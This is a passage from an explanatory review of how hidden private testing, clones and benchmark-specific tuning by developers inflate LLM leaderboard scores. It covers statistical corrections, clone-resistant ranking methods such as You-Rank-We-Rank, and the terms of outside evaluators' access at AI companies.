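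Anthropic used that power to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. METR had the same rights for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. In that review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

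Leaderboard readers get no such sign that results are missing. Arena could add a note to a model's entry saying that its developer had tested other variants and kept the results private. The note would reveal no scores but would give readers a reason to ask how many variants the developer had tested.

OpenAI offered similar rights the following month. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The groups can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement.

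Evaluators' right to publish covers only the work they are allowed to do. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, with access limited to agreed areas, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. A developer that decides which systems evaluators can examine, and for how long, can still influence what they find, even if it can't stop them from publishing.

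## Correcting a published score when the number of tries is unknown

Most leaderboards don't publish the number of private tries, so readers who want to correct for them have only the published scores. The formula for the best of several noisy scores gives the amount of luck to subtract, but outsiders don't know two of its inputs: the number of variants the developer tested and the within-family correlation, which describes how closely the variants' errors moved together.

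The right deduction depends heavily on both the number of variants tested and their correlation. On SWE-bench Verified, a developer that published the best of five equally good variants with a correlation of 0.9 would gain about 0.7 points by luck, on average. Publishing the best of 27 with a correlation of 0.4 would gain about 2.8 points, and testing a single variant would gain nothing. The three published scores would look alike, so any fixed deduction would be too large for some developers and too small for others.

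### How many hidden tries a lead can withstand

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Chen Yang and Jun Chen ask how many hidden tries there would have to be before a published lead stopped being convincing, rather than guessing how many there were. The idea comes from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who asked in 1979 how many unsuccessful studies would have to be sitting in researchers' file drawers to overturn a published finding.

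Their method takes one developer's lead over one rival and tests the sceptic's explanation, which is that none of the developer's variants is truly better than the rival's model. If the developer tested k variants and published the best, the lead that readers see is

$$M = \max(S_1, \ldots, S_k) - S_{\text{rival}}$$

Dividing M by its standard error gives z. If a developer tests only one variant and it is exactly as good as the rival, z exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time, so a z above that threshold usually counts as evidence of a real advantage. With more tries, luck produces a large z more often, so the threshold has to rise.

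How far it should rise depends on how good the hidden variants are, which readers don't know either. Yang and Chen therefore assume the worst case mentioned earlier, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival. Weaker variants would be less likely to produce a large lead by luck, and if any variant were stronger, the sceptic would be wrong.

They also have to allow for shared luck. If the rival's score happens to be too low, all the variants appear to be ahead of it, so their leads rise and fall together even when their own errors are unrelated. Let ρ_w be the within-family correlation and ρ_b the correlation between a variant's error and the rival's. The leads of any two variants then have a correlation of

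$$r = 1 - \frac{1-\rho_w}{2(1-\rho_b)}$$

and the chance that luck alone produces a lead of at least z is

$$p_k(z) = \mathbb{E}_H\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z-\sqrt{r}\,H}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}\right]$$

Here H is the luck that all the leads share, and the formula averages over its possible values. Once H is fixed, the leads vary independently, so the chance that all k stay below z is the chance that a given lead does, raised to the power k.

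Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average score on six tests. On the first version of the board, the top model led its nearest rival from another developer by about 1.05 percentage points. The standard error of that lead was 0.40 points, so z was 2.61. The probability that a single variant no better than the rival would produce a lead that large is about 0.0045.

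A simple check, the Bonferroni rule, needs no correlation at all. With k tries, the chance that at least one of them produces such a lead can't be more than k × 0.0045. This stays within 5% for up to

$$\frac{0.05}{0.0045} \approx 11 \text{ tries}$$

The lead is therefore unlikely to be luck even with 11 hidden tries, regardless of how the variants are related. With 27 tries, the upper limit on the probability of getting such a lead by luck is about 12%, which is too high to dismiss luck.

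The Bonferroni rule is stricter than necessary when variants are alike, because they tend to be lucky on the same questions. The full formula gives a higher limit for each assumed correlation. The table lists the limits for the first-place lead at four correlations.

| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Hidden tries the lead withstands |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 |
| 0.56 | 17 |
| 0.71 | 30 |
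| 0.86 | 165 |

The lead withstands 27 tries only if the correlation is at least 0.69. The number 27 is only a reference point taken from Meta's tests on Arena, and the curve doesn't estimate how many variants this developer tried.

The same formula shows why 27 related variants can count as about 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how correlated they are. If ρ_b is 0.5 and the variants have a correlation of 0.86, the lead has to exceed 2.31 standard errors, the same threshold as for about 5 independent tries. If the correlation is 0.42, the threshold rises to 2.77 standard errors, the same as for about 19 independent tries.

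The method uses the lowest correlation between any two variants because an average can hide an exception. If 26 variants are nearly identical and one is quite different, the average correlation is high, but the different one still gives the developer a second real chance at a lucky score.

Yang and Chen checked their formula on families of models whose scores were all public. They adjusted the scores so that no model was truly better than the rival, redrew the test questions 100,000 times, and picked the top scorer each time. In all 12 families, large leads appeared no more often than the formula predicted. The formula clearly failed one of 18 further checks on models they had trained themselves. In that check, luck produced a lead of 1.5 standard errors 18.9% of the time instead of the predicted 18.5%, an error small enough that it would rarely change a conclusion.

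A lead that passes the threshold shows that at least one of the developer's variants beats the rival, though not necessarily the one it released. The threshold still keeps the overall chance of approving a released model that isn't truly better at or below 5%. A lead that fails may still be real, but the evidence is too weak to rule out luck.

### How alike a developer's variants are

Outsiders can't measure the correlation among variants they have never seen, so Yang and Chen measured it in related models that were public. In 12 families from the Open LLM Leaderboard, each with three to eight members, the average correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. The lowest correlation between any two members of a family was 0.57. In a broader collection of 45 families, scored on a different test, 17 contained a pair with a correlation below 0.56.

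They also trained 80 variants of their own, in six groups, and tested each on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Most groups learned from example answers, with training that adjusted either the whole model or a small set of added weights. One group used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with the better one marked.

| Base model and training | Variants | Median correlation, all questions pooled | Median correlation of the ranked score | Lowest correlation of the ranked score |
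|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, added weights | 20 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B, added weights | 20 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, added weights | 20 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, preference training | 10 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, whole model | 5 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, added weights | 5 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Preference training changed the models least and left their errors the most similar. How developers produce variants can therefore matter more than which base model they start from.

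The two median columns differ because they weight the tests differently. One pools all the questions and measures how often two variants succeed or fail together. MMLU has 14,042 questions and GSM8K has 1,319, so the pooled figure mostly describes MMLU. The ranked score gives the two tests equal weight, and the average from a small test is noisier than the average from a large one. In the fifth group, GSM8K accounted for 91% of the random error in the ranked score, though it had only 9% of the questions.

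The variants in that group had a correlation of 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K. Weighting these by each test's share of the error gives about 0.45, close to the 0.46 that Yang and Chen measured for the ranked score. Selection is based on the ranked score, so the formula should use 0.46. An auditor who used 0.89 instead would conclude that the first-place lead could withstand more than 165 tries, when the correct number for variants like these is between 13 and 17.

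Even with the right score, the correlation depends on what counts as a fresh test. The figure of 0.46 applies if a new version of MMLU would contain different questions on the same 57 subjects. If the subjects could change too, the correlation in the same group would be 0.92. Related models tend to be strong in the same subjects, so a new mix of subjects would raise or lower their scores together.

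This doesn't make the first-place lead any safer, because changing the subjects also makes the variants' errors more similar to the rival's, which raises the required correlation from 0.69 to 0.86. The first figure is the right one for readers interested in how models handle exactly these subjects, while those interested in academic knowledge more broadly have a reason to prefer the second.

Correlation is a smaller problem on Arena, where different people vote on each variant. Yang and Chen fitted Bradley–Terry scores to 135,632 public battles and found correlations between −0.05 and −0.02 for pairs of models from the same developer, which is close to zero after allowing for how the scores are calculated. Arena scores therefore need nearly the full correction for independent tries. The number of variants is the only important unknown left for outsiders, so a declared count would be more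 useful on Arena than on a fixed test.

If Arena published how many variants each developer tested, readers could work out how large a lead should be before they believe it. Suppose two models have 3,000 votes each and their errors are independent. A lead of about 15 points would pass the 5% test if the developer tested one variant, but a developer that tested 27 would need a lead of 2.73 standard errors, or about 24 points. With 1,000 votes each, the thresholds rise to about 26 and 42 points.

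### Whether the first-place lead holds up

A required correlation of 0.69 seems attainable, since about half of the 12 public families reached it. But this figure assumes that the standard error of the lead and the correlation with the rival are known exactly. Readers have to estimate both from the published model's own results, and choosing a model for its high score may also bias these estimates in its favor.

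Allowing for error in the correlation with the rival raises the requirement from 0.69 to 0.76, and also allowing for error in the standard error raises it to 0.85. With both adjustments, the lead withstands only 8 tries instead of 17 at a correlation of 0.56. At a correlation of 0.42 it withstands 7, which is below the Bonferroni limit of 11 because that limit was also calculated as if the standard error were exact.

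In all 12 public families, the lowest correlation between any two models was below 0.85. It was highest, at 0.79, in a family of only three models. In a family of 27 it would probably be lower, because each added model creates new pairs, any of which could be the least similar. The private family could still be more uniform than any of these, for example if it consisted of snapshots taken close together in one training run. Without such an explanation, though, the first-place lead is convincing if the developer tried five variants but not if it tried twenty.

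The leaderboard's public records give some idea of which is more plausible. They list 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations, an average of six each, and 3.2% of the organisations submitted at least 27 models. These totals combine unrelated models and leave out private tests, so they don't show how many tries an organisation made before publishing any one entry.

Some economists estimate the amount of hidden searching from researchers' incentives. Yang and Chen cite a study by Adam McCloskey and Pascal Michaillat that found the usual 5% standard in medical research should be about five times stricter, or about 1%. The first-place lead would meet that standard, since 0.0045 is below 0.01. But another trial or analysis in medicine probably costs more than another variant of a model, so the medical figure may be too lenient for leaderboards. Readers also can't infer from incentives how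 similar the hidden variants were.

All of these calculations still depend on the developer having fixed its variants before seeing any benchmark scores.

### Correcting for the entries readers can see

Selection also happens in public, among the entries on the board. The luck this introduces is easier to estimate because all the competing scores are available. Xu and colleagues subtract 0.90 points from the two leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which corrects only for this public selection.

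Their method imitates the selection with smaller random tests. It draws 268 of the 500 tasks, allowing repeats, and ranks all 173 models on that sample. The winner usually scores higher on the sample than on the full 500 tasks, because the sample happens to suit it. Xu and colleagues average this excess over 5,000 draws and multiply it by √(268/500), or 0.73, since scores from 500 tasks are less noisy than scores from 268. The correction for first place is 1.12 points. Two models share first place, so each gets the average of the corrections for first and second place, or 0.90 points.

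The standard bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, but that would treat the observed gaps between close models as real, when they are partly luck. Smaller samples are noisier, so nearly equal models change places more often, as they would on a new test.

The same draws show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-place model in 26.4%. For each model, Xu and colleagues found the range of ranks covering the middle 80% of its results. The leaders' ranges run from first to sixth, and the 13 models whose ranges include sixth place form the top tier.

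The size of this tier depends on choices that readers may not notice. With 95% ranges, it would contain 24 models. If tasks from the same software project tended to be easy or hard together, it would shrink to 4. The estimated inflation for first place changes much less under that assumption, from 1.12 to 1.16 points.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction in two ways. In the split-half test described earlier, it reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They then simulated 100 benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores. The correction reduced the average overestimate of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21, while the standard bootstrap reduced it to 0.46.

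The correction is less helpful for judging an individual score. In the simulation, the typical error fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because ordinary sampling error remains after the correction removes the average excess. The method can also subtract too much from a clear winner's score. In an example with two models whose true scores were 10 points apart, the real bias was below 0.01 points, but the method subtracted about 0.18.

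This correction can't account for hidden tries because it re-ranks only the models in the public table. If one entry were far ahead of everything else on SWE-bench Verified, it would win almost every draw, and the correction would be close to zero. Yet that entry could be the best of 27 equally good private variants, and with a correlation of 0.8 between them, its score would be about 1.6 points too high. The public table would be the same if the developer had tested one variant and happened to get that score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that selective reporting can add bias beyond what they correct.

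### When the developer reports on its own search

A developer has the information that outsiders lack, so it can measure its chosen variant more directly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a procedure called SIREN for developers who search for better prompts or programs to use with a fixed model:

1. The developer finishes the search and fixes a shortlist of candidates.
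2. It takes a new set of test items that the search didn't use and splits them at random into two halves.
3. It scores the candidates on one half and gives more weight to those with higher scores.
4. It applies these weights to the candidates' scores on the other half, which gives one estimate.
5. It repeats the split, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the estimates.

Each item therefore helps choose among the candidates in some splits and measure them in others, but never does both in the same split. To get error bars, SIREN randomly varies the influence of each item 2,000 times. The calculation includes each item's effect on the weights, which an ordinary confidence interval for the winner leaves out.

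Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Their 176 cases combined the two subjects with eleven open models, two search methods and four search budgets. Scoring the winner on the same items used to choose it gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the study's reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

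That comparison makes SIREN look more accurate than it is, because the reference value describes SIREN's weighted mixture of candidates, not the single best one. In the main experiments, the weights are almost equal. If one candidate scores 35% and another 30%, they get weights of 51% and 49%. The reference is therefore close to the average quality of the shortlist, and a good candidate should score above it even without luck.

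Zhang and colleagues also used fresh data to check each method against what it was meant to measure. The winner's score was off by an average of 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24. In 165 of the 176 cases, both were right about whether the search had improved on the model's default prompt. Most of the apparent 1-to-3-point exaggeration therefore seems to have been the real difference between the best candidate and a random one from the shortlist.

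SIREN has a stronger case for more reliable error bars. In simulations with candidates of nearly equal quality, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner in each split, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% when it used gradual weights. A developer could make the weights favour the best candidate more strongly to bring the reported score closer to the score of the product it plans to release, but the intervals would then be less reliable when candidates are nearly tied.

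For a company with one finished model, it is simpler to test that model once on items that weren't used to choose it. SIREN is more useful to a team that wants to report what its search method achieves at a given budget, or that has too few items to reserve some for a final test. Neither approach is enough by itself to convince a sceptical outsider. A developer could run SIREN on several shortlists and publish only the best result, so readers would still need to know how many shortlists were tried. SIREN's guarantees also assume a fixed shortlist, and Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work.

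### When ordinary noise already hides the order

Yang and Chen examined 394 leads on the Open LLM Leaderboard, each the gap between a model and the next-ranked model from a different developer. Only three were statistically significant at the 5% level, even before any correction for hidden tries. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of the lead needed for significance. Hidden tries may seem a minor concern when most neighbouring models are already too close to separate.

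For the other 391 leads, the number of hidden tries doesn't matter, because the scores wouldn't show which of the two models was better even if every developer had tested only one. Readers who ignore small gaps already avoid much of the harm private testing can do.

Neighbouring models are the hardest to separate, however, because sorting puts each model next to its closest competitors. Hidden tries can also change the result for the few leads that do pass. Of the three that pass on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the second-place model's lead still passes with 27 tries under the Bonferroni rule, the first-place model's result depends on the correlation, and the third-place model's lead fails after three tries. Yang and Chen also checked 30 leads near the top of the leaderboard's second version. Five passed without a correction, and two still passed when Yang and Chen assumed 27 tries.

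Developers who test more variants also benefit more from noise. Suppose one developer tests 27 variants and a rival tests one. If all 28 are equally good and their errors are independent, the first developer finishes ahead 96% of the time. Its lead will often be too small to be statistically significant, but it still ranks higher on a board that sorts by score. A reader who sees two statistically tied models can't tell that one of them was almost certain to rank above the other.

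Showing tiers instead of single ranks would remove much of that reward, at least for models well inside a tier. Larger tests would also help. From their results for SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 2,500 tasks to reduce the average luck in the top score to half a point, and about 10,000 to reduce it to a quarter of a point. Those estimates cover only the luck of being first among the visible entries, but the luck from hidden tries also shrinks with the standard error. A larger test therefore reduces it even when nobody outside the company knows the number of tries.

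## Ranking methods that make extra entries unprofitable

Subtracting luck from a published score doesn't limit how many models a developer can enter. A leaderboard could also change how it computes ranks so that extra entries bring no gain. Hays and colleagues propose such a method for Arena that targets clones, meaning identical or nearly identical copies of one model that a developer enters separately.

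### Why an extra copy pays

Hays and colleagues first show that Arena's standard ranking rewards clones even when voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and every pair of models gets the same number of votes. If the board has enough models and votes, a developer still gains by entering another copy of a model that has a real chance of first place but isn't certain of it.

The gain comes from the lottery ticket effect described earlier. The copy also slightly changes the competition for every other model, and this "new competitor effect" can help or hurt the developer. On a board with enough models and votes, the lottery ticket effect matters more.

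If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 1 in 10 chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, the board has 14 equally good entries, and that developer's chance rises to 5/14, or 36%, while the other nine fall to 7% each. If all ten enter five copies, each developer's chance returns to 10%, but the same votes are now split among fifty models. Each model gets a fifth as many votes as before, so its standard error is about 2.2 times as large.

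One step in the published proof wrongly assumes that the chance of two copies both beating every rival is no higher than if their results were independent. With ten equal developers, one of which enters an extra copy, that chance would be at most 1 in 100. It is actually 1 in 55, because both copies benefit when the rivals are unlucky. The conclusion still holds in this example, since the extra copy raises the developer's chance of first place from 10% to 18%.

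Hays and colleagues estimated the gains from cloning on a real leaderboard, using a snapshot of Arena from January 1, 2026. They treated the published scores as the true ones, generated artificial votes, and cloned each model up to five times, recording the best rank among the copies. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. Additional clones raised them further, but by less each time.

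The gains were largest on the boards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, where the average pair of models had fewer than 30 votes. They were much smaller on the main text board, which had more votes per pair. Clones helped most where many models had similar scores, and did little for the very best and very worst models.

The simulation gave each copy a full set of new votes. On the real site, copies would also take votes from other models and make those models' scores noisier.

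### You-Rank-We-Rank

Arena could try to ban clones, but it would have to recognise them. It can't inspect the weights of most proprietary models, and a developer could alter each copy slightly. A cap on variants avoids this problem, but it also restricts developers whose models really are different. The method that Hays and colleagues propose, You-Rank-We-Rank, works without any information about which entries are copies:

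1. Each developer ranks its own models in advance, before it knows how they will score.
2. The platform estimates every model's score from the votes in the usual way.
3. If a model scores above one that its developer ranked higher, the platform lowers its score to match.
4. The platform ranks all the models by their corrected scores and uses the developer's order to break ties between its own models.

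If R̂ is the usual estimate, the corrected score of model j is

$$\check{R}_j = \min\{\hat{R}_k : k = j \text{ or the developer ranked } k \text{ above } j\}$$

Two identical clones with a true score of 1200 might score 1210 and 1190 by luck. The developer had to name a first choice before seeing these scores, so it was equally likely to have named either one.

| | First choice | Second choice | Top score, standard ranking | Top score, You-Rank-We-Rank |
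|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice is lucky | 1210 | 1190 | 1210 | 1210 |
| Second choice is lucky | 1190 | 1210, lowered to 1190 | 1210 | 1190 |
| Average | 1200 | 1200 before correction | 1210 | 1200 |

Under the standard ranking, the developer's top score is 1210 either way. Under You-Rank-We-Rank it averages 1200, the same as for a single entry.

The same reasoning applies to any number of clones. None of a developer's models can finish above the developer's first choice, so the developer's top score is always the score of that first choice, and the other copies can't raise it by chance. For 27 public clones with 1,000 votes each, this would remove the average inflation of about 22 points.

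The correction can lower scores but not raise them, so it can underrate the models of a developer that has several good ones. If five different models are equally good and each has 1,000 votes, the one ranked fifth receives the lowest of the five scores, which is about 13 points too low on average.

Hays and colleagues prove that the method is approximately clone-proof. With enough models and enough votes per pair, a developer can gain no more than a chosen amount, however small, by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. This holds whatever rankings the developers submit. However, the proof assumes a fixed limit on how many models each developer enters and an equal number of votes for every pair, whereas Arena shows new and leading models more often.

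The theorem doesn't specify how many votes are enough. One term in its error bound grows with the number of models, and if that number doubles, each pair needs about 2.8 times as many votes to keep the term the same size. The simulations are therefore better evidence for boards of realistic size. When developers ranked their models correctly, cloning gained them almost nothing on average, even on boards with few votes. A few models still rose by up to about two places because of the competitor effect.

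Correct rankings also make the board more accurate. Hays and colleagues prove that the largest error among the models' scores can't increase, although an individual score can become less accurate, as the fifth model's does above. On all six boards they simulated, the final order was closer to the true one than the standard ranking was, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models.

### When developers rank their models wrongly

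A developer may not know which of its models voters will prefer. To test how much such mistakes matter, the researchers made between 30 and 400 random swaps in the developers' rankings on a board of about 300 models. You-Rank-We-Rank remained more accurate than the standard ranking until the number of swaps was about as large as the number of models.

A developer may also have a reason to misrank its models, because Arena's users can look at smaller boards within the main one. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model. Neither can win the main board, but the open-weight model could come first among open-weight models. If the company truthfully ranks the closed model first and that model scores 1190 by bad luck, the open-weight model's score drops from 1205 to 1190, and it loses to a rival on 1200. The company could avoid this by ranking the open-weight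 model first.

With enough votes, an unlucky score of this kind is so rare that the company has almost nothing to gain from misranking. But Hays and colleagues acknowledge that a board with that many votes needs their method least, since a company gains little from clones there anyway. They offer two variants for boards with fewer votes.

The uncertainty-aware variant applies the developer's order only to models whose confidence intervals overlap. Clones' intervals nearly always overlap, so the correction still applies to them. Once there are enough votes to clearly separate two models, the votes determine their order. As votes accumulate, the leaderboard reaches the correct order even if a developer ranked its models badly.

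That may take a long time, because the intervals have to hold for every pair of models at once. On a board of 300 models, keeping the overall error rate at 5% means extending them about 4.9 standard errors each way, instead of the usual 2. For the votes to override the developer, two models would have to score about 107 points apart with 1,000 votes each, or about 34 points apart with 10,000 votes each.

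The local variant makes the correction separately on each board. The closed model doesn't appear on the open-weight board, so it can't pull down the open-weight model there, and the company has no reason to misrank the two. Hays and colleagues prove that if a developer enters one copy of each model, truthful ranking is its best policy with any number of votes. But the same two models can appear in different orders on different boards, which may confuse users.

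### Private tests and later entries

You-Rank-We-Rank covers only public entries. If a developer tests 27 clones in private and releases the one that happens to score highest, it has no other public model to rank that one against, so the method can't correct the score. If the platform counts the private votes towards the public score, the developer keeps its 22 points at launch.

Hays and colleagues argue that private testing doesn't let luck inflate a model's public score if that score uses only votes cast after the private test. They recommend private testing under that condition because it helps developers rank their own models correctly. Comparing a handful of models with each other takes far fewer votes than placing each of them among hundreds. But Arena appears to pool the earlier votes with the new ones, which would violate the condition.

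The method also assumes that developers submit all their models at once. In practice they release them over months, and the researchers warn that a developer could exploit this by entering a clone, checking its score, and then entering another ranked above it until one scored well. If the first two clones scored 1190 and 1195 and the third scored 1215, the third would keep its score because nothing was ranked above it. The Ladder handles repeated tries by not publishing small improvements, but You-Rank-We-Rank has no such filter. A platform could place new models at the bottom of the developer's list, but then a much better new model could never score higher than the old ones.

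Entries under different names cause a similar problem. The correction applies only within each developer's list, so a company that entered copies through three partners would have three first choices, none of which would limit the others.

### Copies of other models

A model can also benefit from extra entries that aren't copies of it. When every pair of models gets the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking as total wins. If someone adds several copies of a model that one contender beats more easily than its rivals do, the contender gains more wins than they do. This can happen because real votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If they did, equally strong models would do equally well against any newcomer.

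Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured this effect on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Adding ten copies of another model could raise a contender by up to 15 places, though one to seven was more typical. The effect should be smaller on the main text board, which has far more votes. You-Rank-We-Rank isn't designed to stop this, because the copies don't need to rank well to raise the contender.

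As a defence, Fleisig and colleagues give more weight to wins by models that perform well against the rest of the field. This reduced the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

Another approach uses ratings that don't change when someone adds an exact copy of a model. Researchers on voting systems have studied this property since the 1980s. One rating method with this property, Nash averaging, rates each model by its results against a balanced mix of opponents. If a model appears twice, the two copies split its share of the mix, so the other models face the same opposition as before. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the property to comparisons with more than two sides, such as two models and the request they answer.

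These ratings protect against duplicates that distort the competition, but a developer can still enter the same model more than once and point to the higher score. Marris and colleagues define a copy as an entry with exactly the same results as the original, whereas two copies on Arena get different votes, so their scores can differ by luck. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ratings of this kind are fairly robust when duplicates differ slightly, while Elo ratings become increasingly skewed. However, that experiment duplicated requests and didn't test whether a developer could benefit from entering the same model repeatedly.

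### The same tuning for every model

Developers can also climb a leaderboard by training a model for the test without using the test questions. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) study this as a game in *Leaderboard Incentives*. Each developer has a model with some underlying ability and can pay for extra training that raises the model's score on one benchmark. The developer's reward depends only on the model's rank.

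In this game, any stable outcome must rank the models by ability, with no developer paying for extra training. But that ranking is unstable if even one developer can overtake the model above it by spending less than the higher rank is worth. The overtaken developer then has a reason to respond, and the competition never settles. Chen and colleagues argue that current benchmarks generally create this situation, especially when the top scores are close together.

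They propose a procedure called tune-before-test, in which the leaderboard's operator gives every model the same benchmark-specific training before scoring it. Training has diminishing returns, so once all the models have had a lot of it, a developer needs far more to gain another point. If the effort of overtaking another model outweighs the benefit at every rank, the only stable outcome is that developers do no extra training and the leaderboard ranks models by ability.

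Chen and colleagues illustrated this with five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They treated size as a stand-in for ability and trained each model for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step. They then fitted curves to the results to estimate how much extra training it would take to swap the order of any two models.

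| Shared tuning before the test | Least extra training that changes the order |
|---|---|
| none | 18 steps |
| 3,000 steps | 384,668 steps |

The larger figure is an extrapolation to more than 100 times the training the researchers carried out, so its exact value means little. The sharp rise is more credible, because the measured scores were already levelling off. But the experiment covers one family of models, and companies' models differ in more than size.

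Tuning every entry takes the operator time and computing power. Chen and colleagues also note that it can blur the difference between what a model can already do and how well it adapts to new training. The operator needs suitable training data and either the model's weights or a tuning service from its developer, and many developers of proprietary models provide neither. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that starts from a single example and then lets the model practise on the test questions. This made the models' rankings on two mathematics tests agree more closely, but the operator still has to train each model.

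Tune-before-test doesn't address lucky selection, because Chen and colleagues model scores without noise. A developer could submit 27 variants, let the operator tune them all the same way, and still publish the luckiest result.
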